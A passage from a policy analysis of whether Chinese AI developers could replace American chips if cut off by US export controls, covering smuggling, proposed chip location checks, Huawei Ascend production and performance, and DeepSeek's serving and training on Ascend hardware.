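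The added risk is greater for ordinary American servers and network equipment, which suppliers can usually sell freely to unlisted companies. Foreign governments may also act on the list. NextShark reports that Malaysia will tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the seven companies listed in November.

Smuggling raises the replacement share, r, only if the developer can buy more smuggled chips than it already does. A single listed company probably could. If it needed an extra 20,000 H100-equivalents in a year, that would be about 4% of the 480,000 that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China in 2025. If every Chinese developer lost overseas rental at once, they would all compete for the same smuggled chips. Replacing the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates they rent would take two and a half years of smuggling at the 2025 rate. Smuggling would therefore do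 much more to offset a listing than to offset the November rule.

### Location checks on chips

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make diversion harder to hide by having the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Companies could use site inspections, sworn statements or a signal that the chip sends when it connects to a network. Infobae reports that MIT Technology Review considers the signal the hardest of these to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September 2026 that it was also the cheapest.

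The chip industry's trade association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him that they could meet them, though they never put this in writing.

By November, the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence bill, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed to keep the act in the final text. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The same package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China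 for at least 18 months.

Without waiting for the law, Nvidia has said it will require neoclouds (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are for US government audits. Megaspeed was one of these companies. Working location checks could have shown whether its 50,000 uncounted chips were in a warehouse in Malaysia or a data centre in China, without relying on Megaspeed to let inspectors in.

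Checks on new exports would have less effect on chips already in China. The checks would reduce r gradually, as those chips age and smugglers find replacements harder to get. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require operating licences for advanced chips.

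## Tests of Chinese chips as a replacement

Location checks could make smuggled Nvidia chips scarcer, but they wouldn't limit sales of Chinese AI chips, and a Chinese developer on the Entity List could still buy those from Huawei and its Chinese rivals. If these chips were as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, the replacement share, r, would be close to 1 and the threat of a cutoff would do little to deter a release.

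To replace American chips, Chinese factories must make enough of their own. The chips must be fast, both individually and in clusters of thousands. The clusters must also complete training runs that last for months, in which one faulty chip can halt all the others. A chip that falls short for training can still be good enough for serving users, because each answer needs only a small group of chips, and if one fails, the operator can send the request to another group.

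### Huawei's chips on paper

Huawei's current generation, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same computing silicon. The 950PR has slower memory and suits processing prompts, the first stage of serving a model. The 950DT has faster memory and is meant for generating answers and for training. The table combines Nvidia's specifications with figures from Epoch AI and *Huawei становится китайской Nvidia* (2026).

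| Chip | Peak speed (H100 = 1) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link to other chips (TB/s, one way) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 | 3.4 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.45 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2.3 | 192 | 8.0 | 0.9 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | About 0.8 | 128 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Ascend 950PR (2026) | 0.5 | 128 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 950DT (2026) | 0.5 | 144 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
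| Ascend 960DT (due early 2027) | 1.0 | 288 | 9.6 | 1.1 |

The speeds are for 8-bit numbers, except the 910C's, which is for 16-bit numbers and is calculated from Epoch AI's production totals. The 950DT has slightly more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, but half the arithmetic speed.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 leads Huawei's 950 by about 7 to 1 at 4-bit precision, which mainly helps with serving models. At 8-bit precision, which matters more for training, Nvidia's B200 leads the 950DT by about 4.5 to 1. Epoch AI expects the 4-bit gap to reach 17.5 to 1 next year, when Nvidia moves to its Rubin chips, if Rubin is compared with the 950. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei moved up the training version of its 960 by three quarters. If that chip arrives on time, the gap would be about 9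 to 1.

Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard Blackwell rack links 72 chips, while Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD will link 8,192. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because all 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can exchange data at full speed at the same time. The SuperPoD groups its chips into racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, and traffic between distant chips shares links that can become congested. Huawei advertises bandwidth of 2 TB/s per chip, which Epoch AI thinks counts both directions. That figure measures how much data a chip can put into the network, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the data reaches distant chips.

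### How many chips China can produce

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, compared with Nvidia's 4.5 million, and will make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. A Wall Street Journal report on Huawei's plans gives the same Huawei figure for 2026. Those 1.5 million chips have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. Half of them are 950PRs, which are poorly suited to training. Another 430,000 are 910Cs, and only 320,000 are 950DTs.

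No comparable total exists for 2027, but it can be roughly estimated from Epoch AI's other figures. Using only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei could produce about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and just under 1 million in 2028. At a constant growth rate, it would produce about 340,000 in 2027. Another 750,000 of its 950PR chips, which Epoch AI thinks don't need high-bandwidth memory, would add 380,000 H100-equivalents. The total of 720,000 is lower than the total for 2026, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year. Production could grow instead if Huawei obtains smuggled memory or Chinese memory factories start up faster.

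Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* reports Huawei's claim that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei gave no sales figures, but the claim could well be true, since the US and Chinese governments have both limited what Nvidia can sell there.

Other Chinese companies make far fewer chips than Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power China produces, so all the others together would produce roughly 220,000 H100-equivalents in 2026. The main rivals include Cambricon, Baidu, Biren, Alibaba's T-Head and Enflame, which Tencent backs. T-Head's chips average only 0.15 of an H100 each in Zakaria's count. These companies also compete with Huawei for the same factories and memory, so some of their growth would reduce Huawei's output.

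A developer that loses American chips would have to wait for Chinese replacements. Companies that switched to Huawei's Ascend 950DT in the past two months face delivery dates in the second half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*. Pravda.ru's *DeepSeek считает юани* names China Mobile, ByteDance, China Telecom and DeepSeek as the largest buyers of the Ascend 950, although its source for the ranking is unclear. DeepSeek would be much better placed to get chips than a developer that first ordered them after being listed.

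### The fabrication and memory bottlenecks

US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so the Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes with older machines. This is slow and produces more defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for Rubin. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made machines to remove this limit before 2030.

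Manufacturing defects explain why the 950 in the table is slower than the 910C. Huawei shrank the chip's two pieces of computing silicon from about 665 mm² each to about 400 mm² each. The chance that a piece has no defects falls exponentially with its area. In Epoch AI's example, 70% of 137 mm² smartphone chips work. At the same defect rate, 18% of the larger Ascend pieces would work and 35% of the smaller ones. A wafer also holds more small pieces, so Huawei would get about 3.3 times as many working pieces from each wafer, and about twice as much total computing power.

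Many of the 910C's larger components reportedly came from TSMC, which makes them hard to replace. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers in 2024 through the company Sophgo, in breach of US controls. Huawei's rivals are also losing access to foreign factories. According to Reuters, cited in Freedom Bunker's *China's Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), the November rules make it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC and Samsung.

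High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. It consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor, and without it the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The United States banned HBM exports to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled about 13 million stacks. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is trying to make its own. Only 20% to 30% of its newest HBM stacks work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*.

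Tom's Hardware and Epoch AI disagree about how much HBM China already makes. Tom's Hardware says no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce it in volume, and found no confirmed production at the smaller company, XMC. In Epoch AI's model, XMC and the larger company supply enough in 2026 for 240,000 950DTs. The sources also disagree about whether the 950PR uses HBM. Epoch AI infers from a photograph and the chip's low bandwidth that it uses cheaper memory, while Tom's Hardware lists a card built on the 950PR with 112 GB of HBM. Huawei calls the memory its own HBM but won't say who makes it. If the 950PR does use true HBM, Huawei has a much larger supply than Epoch AI's model assumes, and the estimate for 2027 is too low.

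Production counts may also overstate what buyers get. Shan and Patel (2026) report in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that only a fraction of the 950's processors and memory stacks meet the target specification. Huawei sorts the rest into weaker versions, pairing slow memory with slow processors.

### Serving models on Ascend chips

The best evidence about serving comes from DeepSeek. On 1 December 2026 it published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend 950 chips, along with measurements from two hours of normal operation. Users received about 138 tokens a second, and the first token typically arrived in 277 milliseconds, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

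A 950DT generated about 30% as many tokens as a Blackwell chip and read prompts about a third as fast, according to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. Better software and a larger group of chips working together had raised its output from 2,469 tokens a second to about 6,800. The result is consistent with the chip's specifications, since generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth and the 950DT has half of Blackwell's. 聯合新聞網 similarly puts the chip at 30% to 40% of a B200's performance. It also reports that Chinese media compared DeepSeek's data with Nvidia's published tests and found the 950DT slightly ahead of the H200.

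DeepSeek reported these figures itself, for a model it adapted to Huawei's hardware, and the conditions were favourable. Requests averaged 98,000 tokens of input, but the system had already processed and stored 97% of it, which left about 2,900 new tokens to process per request. A service whose users mostly send new documents would do worse. Still, DeepSeek is serving real customers this way, and other owners of Ascend chips can now check its software.

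Serving users on Ascend chips also helps with training because it frees Nvidia chips. The developer in the earlier example has lost access to new American chips and uses 40% of its existing ones to serve users. If it moved all serving to Ascend, it would have 1.67 times as many Nvidia chips for training and research. With training compute growing 2.5 times and methods improving threefold each year, that would recover about three months of delay. Later growth in user demand also wouldn't reduce its training compute.

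### Training models on Ascend chips

The best-documented large training run on Chinese-designed chips is Huawei's. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model with 135 billion weights, all active for every token, which Huawei trained on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which is more than Zhipu's GLM-5 needed ten months later and nearly half the estimate for Kimi K3.

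Huawei's team had to prevent loss spikes, sudden jumps in a model's error that can ruin a training run. The team says it eliminated them with a new way of normalizing the signals between layers. Pangu Ultra is good evidence that an Ascend cluster can complete a large run when Huawei's engineers design the model for the cluster.

DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's models are harder to train on a cluster than Pangu Ultra because they send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, often on different chips. The weights of its later V4 model show a pattern characteristic of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. DeepSeek plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main training hardware for V5 in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei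 Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026).

*SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a research institute in Shenzhen, describes the difficulties in more detail. The team further trained the finished DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on Ascend 910C chips. With the publicly available software, the chips achieved only 11.67% of their rated speed. Communication between chips took up more than half of the working time. DeepSeek's attention method also left much of the hardware idle because it fetches scattered pieces of data. The team rewrote the software and raised the speed to 34.22% of the rated speed, not far below the 40% assumed for Nvidia chips in earlier sections. It kept a run stable for 800 steps on 128 chips. A flagship's main run uses thousands of chips for months, so this test provides little evidence about reliability at full size.

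*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) reports problems with moving training between different kinds of chip. It covers Ling, a 300-billion-weight model that Ant Group trained without top-end chips. The team saw loss spikes and uneven use of the model's subnetworks, and found that small rounding differences between types of hardware could build up over a long run.

The evidence for the two listed developers is thinner. Zhipu has worked with Huawei on Ascend systems, but *SLAI T-Rex* groups Zhipu's GLM-5 with models whose training methods depend on Nvidia's software or Google's chips. The Unemployment Labs analysis also points to Nvidia chips, so Zhipu's record since its listing isn't evidence that Chinese chips can train a flagship model. iFlytek redirected $337 million from a planned share sale to renting Chinese computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Sept. 30)* (2025). That is a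 substantial sum, but it doesn't establish the size or success of any training run.

### What a run the size of Kimi K3's would need

If the 950DT also reached 34% of its rated speed, repeating Kimi K3's main training run in 90 days would take about 18,000 chips, compared with 7,700 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. Those 18,000 chips would fill slightly more than two SuperPoDs and make up 6% of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Doing five times as much computation in six months, to allow for experiments, would take about 45,000 chips, which would cost $900 million at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each.

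A rich developer near the front of the queue could therefore replace its losses, but the industry as a whole couldn't. Chinese developers rent an estimated 1.2 million H100-equivalents abroad, and matching that with 950DTs would take more than seven years of production at the 2026 rate.

Using more chips also means more breakdowns. *L4* (2025) found that 74.1% of failures in large training jobs happen during the training itself, when they waste the most computing. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs that spent 97% of its time on productive training.

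Suppose each chip fails once every 50,000 hours on average, and each failure stops the training run for 15 minutes. A cluster of 7,700 H100s would stop every 6.5 hours and lose about 4% of its time. A cluster of 18,000 Ascends would stop every 2.8 hours and lose 9%. If the Ascends failed twice as often, they would lose 18%. These failure rates are invented, but losses of this size would slow training without preventing it. Failures that engineers can't diagnose, or that corrupt the model without being noticed, are more serious, and DeepSeek's experience with R2 suggests they may be the main obstacle.

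### Why 2027 matters

Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. Huawei's SuperPoDs for training are still in testing, and the company expects to ship them in quantity around the end of 2026 or early 2027. A three-month training run on them could finish by the summer of 2027.

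Kyle Chan expects the switch to Chinese hardware to widen the gap between Chinese and American models at first, but he thinks it could later leave China's AI industry less exposed to foreign restrictions. He measures progress by how well models trained entirely on Chinese chips perform. Pangu Ultra, which was trained on Huawei's Ascend chips, comes closest so far, but a good deal of Ascend production up to 2025 used foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found TSMC processors and Korean memory.

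The two views are compatible, and Epoch AI's production figures support the first half of Chan's. Shan and Patel are more optimistic about Huawei's software system, which they call "already mature and well developed", and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI considers it years behind Nvidia's. *SLAI T-Rex* supports a view between these two, since the standard software performed badly but a skilled team almost tripled its speed.

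The outcome would greatly affect deterrence. In the earlier example, where the developer's stock covers the first year after a listing, the threat still worked when the developer could replace a quarter of its later losses. If Chinese chips let it replace half, r rises to 0.60 and it loses 80 by publishing, less than the 100 it gains, so it publishes. The threat stops working once the developer can replace more than about 38% of the later losses.

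### Does denial speed up the substitute?

Chinese buyers' actions since November partly support the critics who say that denying China American chips makes it replace them sooner. Freedom Bunker relays a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Although Beijing had encouraged companies to buy Chinese chips for years, Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips and computing. The new rule led Tencent to change its plans within two weeks, and it may now move up to half of that spending.

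Huawei also bought foreign parts while it still could, including TSMC wafers and a stockpile of Korean memory. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said that export controls forced the company to build a domestic supply chain, according to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*.

Denial has probably helped Huawei most by improving its software. Chipmakers improve their software by working with demanding customers, and DeepSeek had little reason to spend months tuning its models for Ascend while it could easily get Nvidia chips. Because DeepSeek published the results, other Chinese developers can use them. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, reports that suppliers of Chinese computing previously had to adapt most such software themselves.

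China would have pursued its own chips without US export controls. Huawei released the first version of its AI chip software in 2018, a year before BIS put it on the Entity List. Beijing now restricts imports of H200s that Washington is willing to license, so US denial can't be the direct reason for those restrictions. The memory chipmaker CXMT also has commercial reasons to expand. Memory prices rose sharply in 2026, and CXMT made a profit of 132 billion yuan in the first nine months, after a loss a year earlier.

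More orders also can't increase chip production while SMIC and CXMT are short of capacity. Reuters reports that SMIC can expand only slowly and that Chinese cloud companies will probably invest less overall in AI. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said of the new rule, "It sets everyone back in China." US controls on chips increase demand for Huawei's chips, but the controls on lithography and memory limit how many it can make. Denying China US chips therefore seems to have moved customers and software to Chinese chips faster, but has so far had little effect on how many of those chips are made.

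Listing a single developer would add only that developer's orders to Huawei's queue, so it would hardly speed up the growth of a Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Rules that cover all of China speed it up far more. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. A developer content to stay a year or two behind the frontier could then get all the chips it needed in China. One that wanted to lead would still be at a disadvantage without Nvidia's chips, because Huawei's 2030 output would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.
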